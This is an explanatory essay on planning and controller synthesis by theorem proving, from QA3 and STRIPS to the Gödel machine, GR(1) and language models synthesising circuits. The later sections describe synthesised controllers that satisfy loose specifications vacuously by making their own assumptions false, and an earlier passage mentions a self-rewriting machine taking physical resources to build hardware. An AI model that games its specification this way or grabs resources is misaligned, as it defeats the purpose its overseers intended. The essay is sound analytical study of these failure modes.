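To get line 3, QA3 had to match "at *d* in state *s*" with "at *d* after a push from *c*". This proof step also makes that push the last action of the plan. Line 5 adds the action before it, and line 7 supplies the starting state. A planner working backwards from the goal would make the same choices in the same order. QA3 found the proof and the plan in a single computation, so it didn't have to work out the plan from a finished proof.

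Different proofs of the same theorem can give the robot different plans, whereas in the tank example controller A's threshold stayed at 4 under both proofs. If the robot could also push the object straight from *b* to *d*, another proof would give a plan with just that push. The robot's plan therefore depends on which proof the search finds first.

### The monkey and the bananas

Green also tried a well-known puzzle by the AI pioneer John McCarthy. Bananas hang from a ceiling, out of a monkey's reach, and there is a box in the room. The theorem is that in some state the monkey has the bananas. QA3 proved it from eight axioms and returned, in slightly shortened form,

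reach(bananas, climb(box, move(box, under-bananas, *s*₀))).

The plan is for the monkey to move the box under the bananas, climb it and reach up. The proof that produces this plan has 21 lines, and the answer contains all three actions by line 17. The last four lines verify that the plan can begin: the box is where the plan needs it to be, nothing is already under the bananas, and the box is movable.

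Green conceded that his axioms were unrealistic. They don't include the monkey's starting position or require it to walk to the box before moving it, so the proof would apply wherever the monkey starts.

### The frame problem

Suppose there is also a lamp at place *e*, and the robot needs to know where the lamp is after the two pushes. A person would assume that it hasn't moved. But A1 to A3 don't imply this, even with an added axiom that the lamp is at *e* in state *s*₁, because *s*₁ is a different state from the ones after the pushes. The model needs further axioms that pushing the object doesn't move the lamp. In general, a logical description of an action has to cover everything the action does *not* change, a difficulty McCarthy called the frame problem.

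Green used one general axiom to cover many objects: if the robot pushes one object, every other object stays where it was. This shortens the model but not the proofs. If a plan has ten actions and depends on a hundred unchanged facts, the prover may need a thousand small inferences to carry those facts through the plan. None of these inferences adds an action, and the program has to find them among all the others it could make.

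Green's general axiom is also sometimes false, since a pushed box can hit another box. The robot, later known as Shakey, was a cart with a camera, a range finder and bumpers but no arm, so it could move things only by pushing them. Boxes slipped, and the floor was uneven. Green therefore proposed that the robot should push, back up, look at where the box had ended up, and make a new plan from there if necessary. Like the monitors for the tank, this method compares the model's prediction with an observation after each step. He pointed out that it also allows a simpler, less accurate model, which shortens the proofs. The guarantee is then weaker, because the proof shows only that the plan would work if every push went as modelled.

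### STRIPS takes the actions out of the logic

Nilsson and Fikes, two of Green's colleagues at the institute, soon gave up on doing everything in one proof. In *STRIPS* (1970), they objected that QA3 mixed two kinds of search. One searches possible states of the world for actions that lead to the goal. The other searches chains of inference for a proof that some condition holds in a particular state. A general prover treats both as manipulation of formulas, which they thought caused "gross inefficiency". They considered the frame problem even more serious.

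Their program, STRIPS, describes an action by a precondition and two lists. For pushing object *u* from *x* to *y* these are:

- Precondition: *u* and the robot are both at *x*.
- Delete list: *u* is at *x*; the robot is at *x*.
- Add list: *u* is at *y*; the robot is at *y*.

To apply the action, the program removes the facts on the delete list, adds those on the add list and keeps everything else. The lamp therefore stays at *e* by default, without a proof. STRIPS still uses QA3, but only to work out what is true within one state, such as whether an action's precondition holds. If the goal isn't yet true, STRIPS uses the unfinished proof to find what is missing and looks for actions that would supply it.

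Nilsson and Fikes worked through an example with a robot at *a*, object B at *b* and object C at *c*. The goal is to have B at a fourth place, *k*, and C anywhere except *c*. STRIPS sends the robot to *c* to push C away, but leaves C's destination open. It then finds that the robot must be at *b* to push B. The robot will be wherever it has pushed C, so STRIPS fills in *b* as C's destination. The final plan is to go to *c*, push C to *b*, and push B from there to *k*. The plan is efficient in the model, but in a real room B would be in the way when C arrived. STRIPS accepts the plan because the model has no rule against two objects being in the same place.

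The lists save a great deal of inference, but they have to be right. If a delete list is missing an item, STRIPS will keep using a statement that is no longer true, even though every inference it makes is valid.

### A revival of planning by proof

Green's approach had little influence on later planners, because most researchers believed that a practical planner could not be built on a theorem prover. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, tried to change their minds. In *Event Calculus Planning Revisited* (1997), he described this work as part of a revival of research that had mostly ended with Shakey. He published the full version as *An abductive event calculus planner* (2000).

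The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, replaces Green's chains of states with a timeline. Its axioms list which facts each event starts and which it ends. Once started, a fact holds until an event ends it. Shanahan added the assumption that the description lists every event and every effect of each action. This assumption deals with the frame problem inside the logic, because the lamp must still be at *e* if no listed event moved it.

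Predicting the result of known events is deduction. Planning starts with a desired result and looks for events that would bring it about. Shanahan's prover collects these events as assumptions, a kind of reasoning called abduction. In one of his examples, the goal is to make a chemical plant safe, which means that its tank is empty and its temperature is low. The tank drains only if the pressure is normal, and the pressure is normal if a valve is open or the boiler is off. The goal follows if, for example, somebody opens the valve, then drains the tank, then cools it, and this list of events is the witness.

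Conventional planners had special routines to keep a later action from undoing what an earlier one achieved. Shanahan found that his prover did the equivalent without them, because a proof that a fact still holds has to rule out events that would end it. The planner was also reasonably fast. On a 1990s laptop it planned a shopping trip for 6 items in 0.44 seconds and for 16 items in 5.52 seconds, with no sign of exponential growth. But he acknowledged that other recent planners did much better on some problems, including Satplan, which turns the question of whether a plan of a given length exists into a large problem in propositional logic. His results are good evidence that planning by proof need not be hopelessly slow, at least on simple problems, but not that it is the best method.

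Shakey also had to stand still while it planned. A prover that works backwards from the goal, as in the table above, finds the last action first, so a robot cannot set off until the proof is complete. Shanahan addressed this by planning in broad steps, such as "deliver the parcel", and breaking the earliest of them into detailed actions first. He later ran a version of the planner on a miniature robot that delivered mail.

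### Programs from proofs

Green's plan works from one starting state, *s*₁. A program has to work for every permitted input, so the matching theorem has a "for every" in front of its "there exists". Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, use theorems of the form

for every *a*, if P(*a*), then there is a *z* such that R(*a*, *z*).

Here *a* is the input, P describes the allowed inputs, and R is the relation that the output *z* must have to the input. One of their examples is the whole-number square root. For every whole number *n* ≥ 0 there is a whole number *z* such that *z*² ≤ *n* < (*z* + 1)². The root of 10, for instance, is 3, since 9 ≤ 10 < 16.

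One way to prove this is by induction. For *n* = 0, take *z* = 0. Now suppose that *z* is the root of *n*, and consider *n* + 1. If *n* + 1 is still less than (*z* + 1)², then *z* is also the root of *n* + 1. Otherwise *n* + 1 must equal (*z* + 1)² exactly, and its root is *z* + 1. This proof contains a program:

- The root of 0 is 0.
- To find the root of *n* + 1, first find the root *z* of *n*. If *n* + 1 < (*z* + 1)², return *z*. Otherwise return *z* + 1.

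The induction has become a program that calls itself on a smaller number, and the two cases have become an "if". The rest of the proof shows that the program is correct.

A different proof gives a different program, which can be much faster. If *z* is the root of ⌊*n*/4⌋, algebra shows that the root of *n* is either 2*z* or 2*z* + 1, and comparing (2*z* + 1)² with *n* determines which. To find the root of 1,000,000, the program from the first proof calls itself a million times, while the program from this one calls itself ten times.

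Logicians know a general version of this, the Curry–Howard correspondence, in which every proof is a kind of program:

- A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "for every *a*, …" is a function that takes a particular *a* and returns a proof for that case.
- A proof of "there is a *z* such that …" is a pair: the witness, and a proof that it has the required property.

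A proof of Manna and Waldinger's theorem is therefore a function that takes an input and returns an output with a proof that the output is correct. Coq and Lean are built on this correspondence between proofs and programs, so people can write both in them. But Lean does not normally keep the witness of an existence theorem for later computation, so anyone who wants a program has to ask explicitly for the witness paired with its proof.

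Early provers had difficulty producing programs with loops or recursion. Green gave QA3 axioms for the programming language Lisp, and it wrote a program that puts two numbers in order. Sorting a list of any length requires induction. Green supplied the induction hypothesis himself, along with a helper function that merges one number into a sorted list. QA3 still failed to find the program in a reasonable time until he rewrote the axioms.

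Manna and Waldinger also saw induction as the main obstacle for the early systems. Newer provers could handle induction, but their designers had dropped the ability to prove existence claims, so these provers were useless for writing programs. Manna and Waldinger designed a system to do both. It keeps a proof in a table with an extra column for the program built so far, which serves the same purpose as Green's answer literal. In 1978 the system had not been implemented.

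### Proofs that contain no plan

Some proofs show that a witness exists without producing one. A famous example comes from the game of Chomp. Two players share a rectangular chocolate bar whose bottom-left square is poisoned. They take turns choosing a square and eating it, along with every remaining square that is neither lower nor further left. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

On any bar with more than one square, the first player can force a win. There are no draws, so one of the two players must have a winning strategy. Suppose the second player has one. Then the second player has a winning reply if the first player begins by eating only the top-right square. But that reply would have removed the top-right square anyway, so the first player could have opened with it and left the same position. The first player would then win, which contradicts the assumption.

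The argument is complete, but it doesn't include a winning opening move. A player who wants to win has to find one by some other method, such as a computer search through the possible games. Proofs like this are called non-constructive.

QA3 could run into a small version of the same problem. In another of Green's examples, one action takes a robot from *a* to either *b* or *c*, and the axioms don't specify which. A second action leads from *b* to the goal, and a third leads there from *c*. QA3 can prove that the goal is reachable, but its answer is either the first action and then the second, or the first and then the third, and the robot can't tell which sequence works.

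Proof by contradiction is not in itself to blame, since all of QA3's proofs were of that kind. The "or" appears because this proof uses the negated theorem twice, with a different plan in the answer literal each time. Green could tell the program to reject such answers. He could also add axioms for a test, and the answer then became a proper plan: take the first action, look where you are, and choose the next action accordingly. (An environment that keeps reacting may call for such a choice at every step.)

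A proof that considers several cases can still yield a single plan. Shanahan describes a patient whose blood type is unknown and two vaccines, one that works for type 1 and one that works for every other type. Giving both works in either case. His planner failed to find this plan because it could not reason by cases about unknown facts in the initial state.

Program synthesis needs only part of a proof to be constructive. *Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1992) requires a "sufficiently constructive" proof, one that provides a method for computing the output. The proof can still use nonconstructive arguments, like the one about Chomp, where they don't affect what the program returns, for example in showing that the output is correct.

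### The Gödel machine

All these provers keep their own code fixed while they search. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led a group at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, proposed a machine that looks for a better version of itself. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose most famous theorems depend on formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine's initial software has two parts. One deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe:

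- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the initial software, including the proof searcher;
- the environment, including what is known about how it responds to the machine's outputs, usually in terms of probabilities;
- the rewards and costs, and how they add up to a total called utility.

In the standard case, utility at time *t* is the expected sum of all rewards from then until the end of the machine's life at time T:

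*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(T)].

The proof searcher tries out pairs, each consisting of a program that would rewrite the machine's code and a possible proof. It is looking for a proof that

*u*(rewrite now) > *u*(do not rewrite now).

When the machine finds the proof it is searching for, it runs the rewriting program, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. The witness, meaning the object that the proof shows to exist, is then the machine's next version.

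If the machine doesn't rewrite its code now, the search continues and might find a better change later. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for any alternative the search might still produce. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is "globally optimal", so the machine can't get stuck by accepting a small improvement that blocks a larger one. This is an advantage over trial and error, but the theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it guarantees a good result in the world only if they are also true. The machine must also ignore any improvement that it can't prove is one.

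Some proofs might be easy, because the machine only has to show which utility is larger, without calculating either. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine will almost certainly save more than the moment it takes to make the change.

In one of Schmidhuber's other examples, the machine gets a larger reward the sooner it proves or disproves Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers. In another, a machine with a life of a hundred years proves that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware out of the physical resources around it. A machine that combined the two would behave rather like Bostrom's agent, which turned the solar system into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A Gödel machine plans over outcomes by design, since expected reward is part of the theorem it tries to prove, so these examples don't settle whether provers in general are planners.

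### What people have built

The proof searcher that Schmidhuber describes is optimal only in a weak sense. It divides its time among all possible proof-generating programs, giving more to shorter ones, so it takes at most a constant factor longer to find a proof than the best of them would. But that factor can be enormous. If the best program is 20 instructions long and there are ten possible instructions, the factor is about 10²⁰. The machine may, however, find some easy improvements early and use them to speed up its own search.

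*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013) is an interview with a member of Schmidhuber's group who was trying to build a Gödel machine in collaboration with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Steunebrink had finished the platform, a system called Sleight, in which a running program can inspect and change its own code and memory at about 50 million points per second. He was still working on a description of Sleight's rules that a program running on it could use in proofs. He was also unsure how well existing provers would handle theorems about code that includes the prover and keeps running while the prover reasons about it.

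He mentioned Löb's theorem as another possible obstacle. The theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove, as a general principle, that everything it proves is true. Suppose a Gödel machine considers switching to a slightly different proof searcher with the same axioms. The natural argument for switching is that the new searcher will make only changes it has proved useful, so its changes will be useful. That argument relies on the principle that the machine cannot prove. Schmidhuber's theorem still holds, because it concerns only rewrites for which the machine has found a proof. But there may be far fewer such rewrites than one would expect, particularly among changes to the proof searcher.

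No one seems to have built a complete Gödel machine. Some recent systems keep the name but replace proof with testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 is a language-model coding agent that edits its own code. It tests each new version on a set of programming problems and uses the scores to help decide which versions to develop further. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, from the same year, also relies on tests, but it rates a version by how well its descendants score.

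Before Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, he used testing in a program that modified itself and later undid any changes that had not been followed by faster progress. He turned to proof because some behaviour takes too long to test. A machine that spends its whole lifetime testing a policy has no time left to use the result. The newer systems avoid this problem by testing agents on tasks they can finish quickly, so they can accept improvements that nobody knows how to prove. But a good score on those tasks does not guarantee that the new version will do well on others, or that its own later changes will be improvements.

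## Synthesising a controller that copes with every environment

A program extracted from one of Manna and Waldinger's proofs reads an input, returns an output and stops, whereas a pump controller has to set the pump every minute without knowing how much water people will draw next. Computer scientists call systems like the controller reactive, because they keep responding to an environment. Reactive synthesis is the search for a reactive system that provably meets a specification.

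The logician Alonzo Church posed the general problem in 1957. In Finkbeiner's lecture notes, *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, a specification is a set of acceptable infinite records of inputs and outputs, and the task is to find a system whose record is acceptable whatever inputs arrive. Most later work is limited to systems with finitely many states, such as circuits, although *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) points out that Church did not explicitly impose that limit.

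For the tank, the inputs are the draws *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃, … and the outputs are the pump settings *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃, …. A controller C is a rule that picks each setting from the draws so far:

*u*₁ = C(), *u*₂ = C(*d*₁), *u*₃ = C(*d*₁, *d*₂), and so on.

Together with the starting level, the earlier draws determine the current level, so "pump at 4 or less" is a rule of this kind. The theorem to prove is now

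∃C ∀*e* Spec(C, *e*),

which reads "there is a controller such that, for every environment behaviour, the specification holds". In verification, the controller was a constant in the statement. Here it is a variable, and a witness for the theorem is a controller.

### Why the controller comes first

The order of "there is" and "for every" matters. Suppose users draw either 0 or 2 litres each minute, and the specification requires the level to be exactly 5 at all times. For every sequence of draws, there is a sequence of pump settings that keeps the level at 5, namely pumping in exactly the minutes when users draw. But no single controller does this for every sequence, because it has to set the pump before the users act. If it pumps and nobody draws, the level rises to 7, and if it doesn't pump and somebody draws, the level falls to 3.

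Amir Pnueli, who introduced temporal logic into computer science, gave a similar example in his 2006 talk *Synthesis of Designs*. A system has to base a grant on a request that has not arrived yet, which he said requires "clairvoyance". In the early 1980s, two groups tried to synthesise programs from temporal logic by checking whether the specification was satisfiable, meaning that at least one record would meet it. A specification can pass this test even if meeting it depends on the environment's cooperation. In 1988 Pnueli's student Roni Rosner argued that a synthesised system should meet its specification even in a hostile environment, and Pnueli and Rosner's 1989 papers made this the standard version of the problem.

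A controller can also be pictured as an infinite tree, an idea from the mathematician Michael Rabin. Each point in the tank's tree has three branches, one for each possible draw, and is labelled with the pump setting the controller chooses there. After ten minutes the tree has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths. A correct controller is a tree in which every path meets the specification. Pnueli and Rosner showed that such a controller exists exactly when a certain formula about trees is valid, so synthesis is still a kind of theorem proving.

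### Specifications in temporal logic

Most work on synthesis uses linear temporal logic, or LTL, to write specifications. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: G means "at every moment from now on", F means "now or at some later moment", and X means "at the next moment". Some examples:

- G(1 ≤ *x* ≤ 9): the water level is always between 1 and 9.
- G ¬(grant₁ ∧ grant₂): two clients never have permission to use a shared line at the same time.
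- G(request₁ → F grant₁): whenever client 1 makes a request, it gets permission then or later.
- G F ready: however long one waits, the device will be ready again.

The formulas about the water level and the shared line are safety properties, so any violation happens at a definite moment. The other two are liveness properties, and no finite record can show a violation of them, because the grant could still come.

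Finkbeiner uses formulas like these to specify an arbiter, a circuit that controls which of two clients may use a shared line. He gives two circuits that meet the specification. One has five states and records which clients are waiting, while the other ignores requests and alternates between the clients.

### Solving the tank as a game

Synthesis algorithms treat the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. Each minute the controller sets the pump, and then the environment chooses how much users draw from the tank. The controller wins if the level stays between 1 and 9 forever. A strategy that wins against the worst possible draws also works for ordinary users, who aren't trying to flood or empty the tank.

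The algorithm starts with all levels that meet the specification, 1 to 9, and asks of each one whether the controller has a setting that keeps the next level in the set for every draw. In symbols, it keeps the levels in

{*x* : there is a *u* such that for every *d*, *x* + *u* − *d* is in the set}.

The algorithm removes the levels that fail and repeats the test with the smaller set, since a level is no longer safe if the environment can force the tank from it to a removed level. When a round removes nothing, the remaining levels are the winning region, the states from which the controller can stay safe forever. Finkbeiner notes that solving a safety game like this takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

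For the original tank, with draws of 0, 1 or 2, one round is enough:

| Level now | Next level with pump on | Next level with pump off | Safe settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 to 4 | −1 to 2 | on |
| 3 to 7 | 3 to 9 | 1 to 7 | on or off |
| 8 or 9 | 8 to 11 | 6 to 9 | off |

A negative level means users want more water than the tank holds. Every level from 1 to 9 has a safe setting, so all nine are in the winning region. This region is an invariant for any controller that follows the table. In verification, somebody has to think of an invariant, but here the algorithm calculates one along with the controllers.

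The pump must run at levels 1 and 2 and must be off at levels 8 and 9. Either setting is safe at each of the five levels from 3 to 7, so 2⁵ = 32 memoryless controllers satisfy the theorem. A memoryless controller is one whose choice depends only on the current level. Two of the 32 are controller A, which pumps at level 4 or below, and controller B, which pumps at level 7 or below. Others are odd, such as one that pumps at levels 3, 5 and 7 but not at 4 and 6. If the controller may also use its memory of earlier minutes, there is no limit to the number of solutions.

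Suppose the tank is a small model of a town's water tower. It starts at 5, and users draw 1 litre in the first minute. Controller B raises the level to 6 and then keeps it between 6 and 9. The controller that pumps only at 2 or less lets the level fall to 4 and then keeps it between 1 and 4. The town would notice this difference if the pump failed. If it stopped while users were drawing 2 litres a minute, the fuller tower would stay within its limits for at least two minutes, while the emptier one might leave them in the first. If the pump stuck on while nobody drew water, the emptier tower would be the one that stayed within its limits for two minutes.

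Both controllers can be proved correct, because the specification requires only that the level stay between 1 and 9. Which one the town gets depends on how the search works, for example on whether it tries "on" or "off" first.

### When no controller exists

If users can draw up to 3 litres a minute, the same calculation now eliminates every level. Level 1 fails in the first round because a draw of 3 litres empties the tank even with the pump on. Level 2 fails in the second because the same draw takes it to level 1. Levels 3, 4 and 5 fail in the next three rounds, and the remaining levels fail in the two rounds after that. The environment wins from every level by drawing 3 litres every minute, because the tank receives at most 2.

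Specifications like this are called unrealisable. Finding this out before anything is built lets an engineer buy a bigger pump, relax the limits or add an assumption. Suppose the engineer knows that users always take nothing in the minute after a 3-litre draw. The state now has to include whether the last draw was 3 litres. The calculation again removes level 1 in the first round, but only for minutes when another large draw is possible. The second round removes nothing, so the controller can keep the tank safe from any starting level between 2 and 9, allowing level 1 only in the minute after a large draw.

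The task was impossible without the new assumption, so the guarantee holds only when the assumption does. If users take 3 litres twice in a row, the theorem guarantees nothing.

### Planning with uncertain outcomes

The controller in the tank game has to stay safe forever, whereas a robot on an errand has to reach a goal and then stop. Researchers in AI planning call the uncertain version of the robot's problem fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning. An action may have several possible results, and the robot observes which one occurred before it acts again. A strong solution is a policy, a function from states to actions, that is certain to reach the goal.

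Green's robot had a problem of this kind, because its first action could take it from *a* to either *b* or *c*. A game algorithm can solve it by starting with a set that contains only the goal and adding states, instead of starting with all the safe states and removing some. It first adds *b* and *c*, because each has an action that leads to the goal. Then it adds *a*, because both results of the first action are already in the set. The policy is to take the first action at *a* and then, at *b* or *c*, the action that leads to the goal. QA3 needed extra axioms to find such a plan, but the game already includes the robot's observation of which state it has reached.

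The connection is exact enough to state as a translation. In *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018), a FOND problem becomes a synthesis problem in LTLf, a version of temporal logic with the same grammar as LTL but for records that end. The robot chooses the actions and the environment chooses their results. The main pieces of the formula are:

- the facts that hold at the start;
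- for each action *a* with precondition *ρ*, the rule G(*a* → *ρ*), so that the robot acts only when it can;
- the possible effects of each action, as assumptions about the environment;
- the goal.

The translation needs the assumptions about effects, because without them the environment could respond to a push by moving the box to the other end of the building.

*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) gives a list of such correspondences. It uses *ω* for what the robot may assume about the environment and *γ* for what it must achieve. Ordinary FOND planning is the case in which *ω* is simply "true" and *γ* is

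Exec ∧ F Goal,

meaning that the robot takes only actions it can execute and eventually reaches the goal. Another variety assumes fairness, roughly that if the robot keeps trying the same action in the same state, every possible result will eventually occur. If a gripper sometimes drops the box, for example, no policy is certain to succeed against a hostile environment, since the gripper might fail every time. Under fairness, trying again until it works is a solution. This assumption can also be written in temporal logic, so it fits into the same framework.

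People also use the connection in the other direction. *FOND Planning for LTLf and PLTLf Goals* (2020) translates problems with temporal goals into the standard input language for planners, so an ordinary FOND planner can solve them. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) uses synthesis to find a best-effort strategy for goals that the robot cannot guarantee. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy succeeds against all the same environment behaviours and at least one more.

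For this class of problems, a tool that searches for a provably correct controller does the same job as a planner. Both tools select a policy based on what its actions would lead to in the model. They don't have to carry out the policy themselves, so a person can read it, change it or discard it.

### The cost of full temporal logic

Church's problem went unsolved for 12 years, until the mathematicians Büchi and Landweber gave a method in 1969 that decides who wins the game and, if the controller wins, constructs a finite-memory strategy for it. The method was hopelessly slow because specifications at the time used a logic that takes very long to translate into a game, and no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time needed. In 1974 the computer scientist Larry Stockmeyer wrote that any attempt to find an efficient algorithm was "foredoomed".

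Synthesis from LTL takes much less time, but that time is still doubly exponential in the worst case because the formula has to be turned into a game. A program first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a record of inputs and outputs and accepts it if it meets the specification. This automaton may need about 2ⁿ states for a formula of length *n*. It can also have several possible next states, for example to allow for different times at which a promised grant might arrive, while a game needs one definite position after each move. Removing these choices can cause another exponential increase. If the automaton had exactly 2ⁿ states and the game had 2 to the power of 2ⁿ positions, a formula of length 10 would give 1,024 states and a 309-digit number of positions.

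Synthesis from LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it takes doubly exponential time on some specifications.

Some related problems have no general algorithm. Pnueli and Rosner showed this for systems made of separate processes that see different inputs, even when there are only two processes. Researchers are still working out which arrangements are solvable. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (2026) settles a question, open since 2022, about processes that exchange messages without acknowledgements. Its authors had expected an algorithm to exist and spent years looking for one. After they had discussed the problem with AI models for weeks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a proof that it is undecidable.

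### GR(1) and the ARM bus

Many practical specifications don't need the whole of LTL. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, describe a fragment called GR(1), short for "general reactivity of rank 1". Its main condition has the form

(G F *p*₁ ∧ … ∧ G F *p*ₘ) → (G F *q*₁ ∧ … ∧ G F *q*ₙ).

The *p*s are things the environment must keep doing, and the *q*s are things the system must keep doing in return. The specification can also include initial conditions and safety rules for both sides.

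Suppose the town wants its tower nearly full from time to time, as a reserve for fires. The requirement G F(*x* ≥ 8) is impossible on its own if the tower starts at 5, because users might draw 2 litres every minute, and then the level can never rise. The engineer can add the assumption that users draw at most 1 litre again and again:

G F(*d* ≤ 1) → G F(*x* ≥ 8).

Now a controller exists. If it pumps at 5, 6 and 7, the level never falls while the pump is running, and it rises whenever users draw less than 2 litres, so it must eventually reach 8. A controller that switches off at 6, say, could get stuck there while nobody draws any water. Of the 32 memoryless controllers, four meet the new requirement. They differ only at levels 3 and 4, which the tower never reaches from a start of 5, so the town gets the behaviour of controller B whichever one the search returns. (An implication is also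 true when its first half is false, so in other systems a controller might satisfy such a formula by preventing the environment from doing its part.)

A GR(1) algorithm takes the system's goals in turn. For each goal, it computes the states from which the controller can either reach the goal or leave the environment forever failing to do one of its own tasks. The controller keeps a counter that shows which goal it is pursuing, and moves to the next goal when it reaches the current one. Bloem and colleagues show that the number of steps is proportional to *m* · *n* · N², where N is the number of states and each step handles a whole set of states at once. This is far better than a double exponential in the formula, although N doubles with every yes-or-no signal, so twenty signals give about a million states.

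They tested the method on the arbiter for a widely used ARM bus, a connection shared by processors and other devices on a chip. Up to 16 devices, called masters, can request the bus. The specification had four assumptions and 11 guarantees. One guarantee requires that, again and again, each master either has the bus or isn't requesting it. ARM's standard doesn't require this fairness, but without it an arbiter could meet the specification without ever granting the bus to any master.

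Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for 12. Most of that time went into constructing the controller rather than checking whether one existed. For one master, the circuit was about as large as one engineers had designed by hand. For ten, it was roughly a hundred times larger, whereas the manual design hardly grew. The circuit's size also depended strongly on how the team wrote the specification, and another group later found a version that was more efficient to synthesise.

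The specification required only fairness, but the synthesised arbiter served the masters in a fixed rotation. Bloem and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm taking its goals in turn, and add that rotation is also the simplest fair scheme.

The specification was short and much easier to change than a hand-written design. Staff at ARM's help desk, who had no background in formal methods, quickly found errors in a draft. Other mistakes became obvious during synthesis, because either no controller existed or the resulting one behaved nonsensically, but their causes were hard to find. Bloem and colleagues also concede that a controller from their algorithm can behave arbitrarily once the environment breaks an assumption.

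Hadas Kress-Gazit, David Conner and colleagues have used the same algorithm for robots, combining its step-by-step decisions with ordinary continuous motion control. Their controllers include some for cars that look for a parking space by themselves.

### Synthesis tools in 2025 and 2026

Full LTL is also more practical than its worst case suggests. Since 2014 researchers have compared their tools in an annual contest, SYNTCOMP, where tools are judged on both the number of problems they solve and the size of their solutions. One problem is to synthesise a circuit that watches 27 clients and signals when all have finished since the last signal. In 2025 the winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 of 1,586 problems in the main LTL synthesis track, and SemML solved 1,295.

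Both tools turn the formula into a game. The ltlsynt tool relies on efficient automata and shortcuts, such as checking for an obvious strategy. SemML tries to avoid building the whole game. It builds a part, checks whether that part is enough to decide the winner, and builds more if it isn't. A machine-learning model predicts which positions are worth exploring. A bad prediction slows the search but can't lead to a wrong controller, because the game solver still has to find a winning strategy.

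*SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) tested a new version of SemML on the 2025 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each. It built a circuit, or a counterexample where no circuit exists, for 1,375 of 1,585 problems. Strix, an older tool, solved 1,330, and ltlsynt solved 1,213. These gaps are larger than they look, because every tool solved 924 of the problems in under ten seconds and no tool solved any of another 128.

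Language models have since overtaken these results. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues gave each specification to a general-purpose model and asked it for a circuit in Verilog, a standard language for hardware design. If the model's answer was that no circuit could work, it had to write a winning strategy for the environment instead. A model checker, a program that exhaustively verifies a design, either proved the answer correct or returned a run in which it failed. The language model could use this run to repair its answer, up to twice.

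| System | First attempt | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |

GPT-5.5 solved 170 more problems than the winner of the 2025 contest. With its reasoning switched off, it solved only 123. The contest problems are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, although the researchers removed names and comments that could serve as hints. But the model checker verified every accepted circuit, so these circuits are correct even if a model remembered them from training.

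The models generate a candidate controller without computing a winning region, so verification must establish that the controller works in every environment. This lets them attempt problems that no algorithm can solve in general, such as designing one circuit that works for any number of clients. Both models found plausible designs for 35 of 57 such problems without feedback. The researchers could check these designs only for particular numbers of clients, so the designs are not proven to work for all of them.

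Křetínský and colleagues explain that when SemML solves the game, it returns a set of correct strategies. Like the table for the tank, this set permits several actions in some states. SemML then searches the set for a small machine, because engineers generally prefer small circuits and the contest rewards them.

For the tank, this preference would lead to controller B, which pumps at 7 or less, if the level reaches the controller as a four-digit binary number. The leading digit is 0 for levels 1 to 7 and 1 for levels 8 and 9, so B needs only a single inverter to run the pump whenever that digit is 0. None of the other 31 controllers is as small. But B overfilled the tank when its readings arrived a minute late. Controller A coped with the same delay, though it needs a few more gates.

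## What the search does with loose specifications

Controller B fails when readings arrive late, a possibility the model of the tank left out. Synthesis can also go wrong when the model is accurate. If the specification is loose, the search may return a controller that does nothing useful, along with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

Suppose the town's water tower gets a flushing valve, which drains 3 litres a minute to clean the pipes, and the controller can open it. The engineer lets *d* stand for all the water that leaves the tower and writes

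G(*d* ≤ 2) → G(1 ≤ *x* ≤ 9),

meaning "if demand never exceeds 2 litres a minute, the level stays between 1 and 9". The controller opens the valve in the first minute. Demand has now exceeded 2, so the first half of the sentence is false, and nothing that happens later can make it true. In logic, an "if … then" statement with a false first half counts as true, so the controller has met the specification for good. It can then leave the pump off and let the tower run dry.

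Logicians call this vacuous truth. "Every lion in this room is asleep" is vacuously true of a room without lions.

Controllers A and B also meet the specification if they keep the valve shut, but nothing in the search favours them. A tool that looks for small circuits would favour the bad controller, which always keeps the valve open and the pump off, because it needs no gates, while B needs one inverter.

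The engineer can fix this by using *d* only for the water that users draw and giving the flushing its own symbol. The controller cannot influence what users draw, so it can no longer make the assumption false. In larger systems, it is often much harder to see which assumptions a controller can influence.

### Controllers that make their assumptions false

In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare the problem to that of a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by working hard or by injuring a player near the end of the match.

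One formal example is a system that answers requests. The specification assumes that the environment keeps making requests forever but never repeats a request before receiving a grant. If both assumptions hold, the system must grant every request at the next moment. A system that never grants anything meets this specification because, after the first request, the environment must break an assumption, either by requesting again without a grant or by never requesting again.

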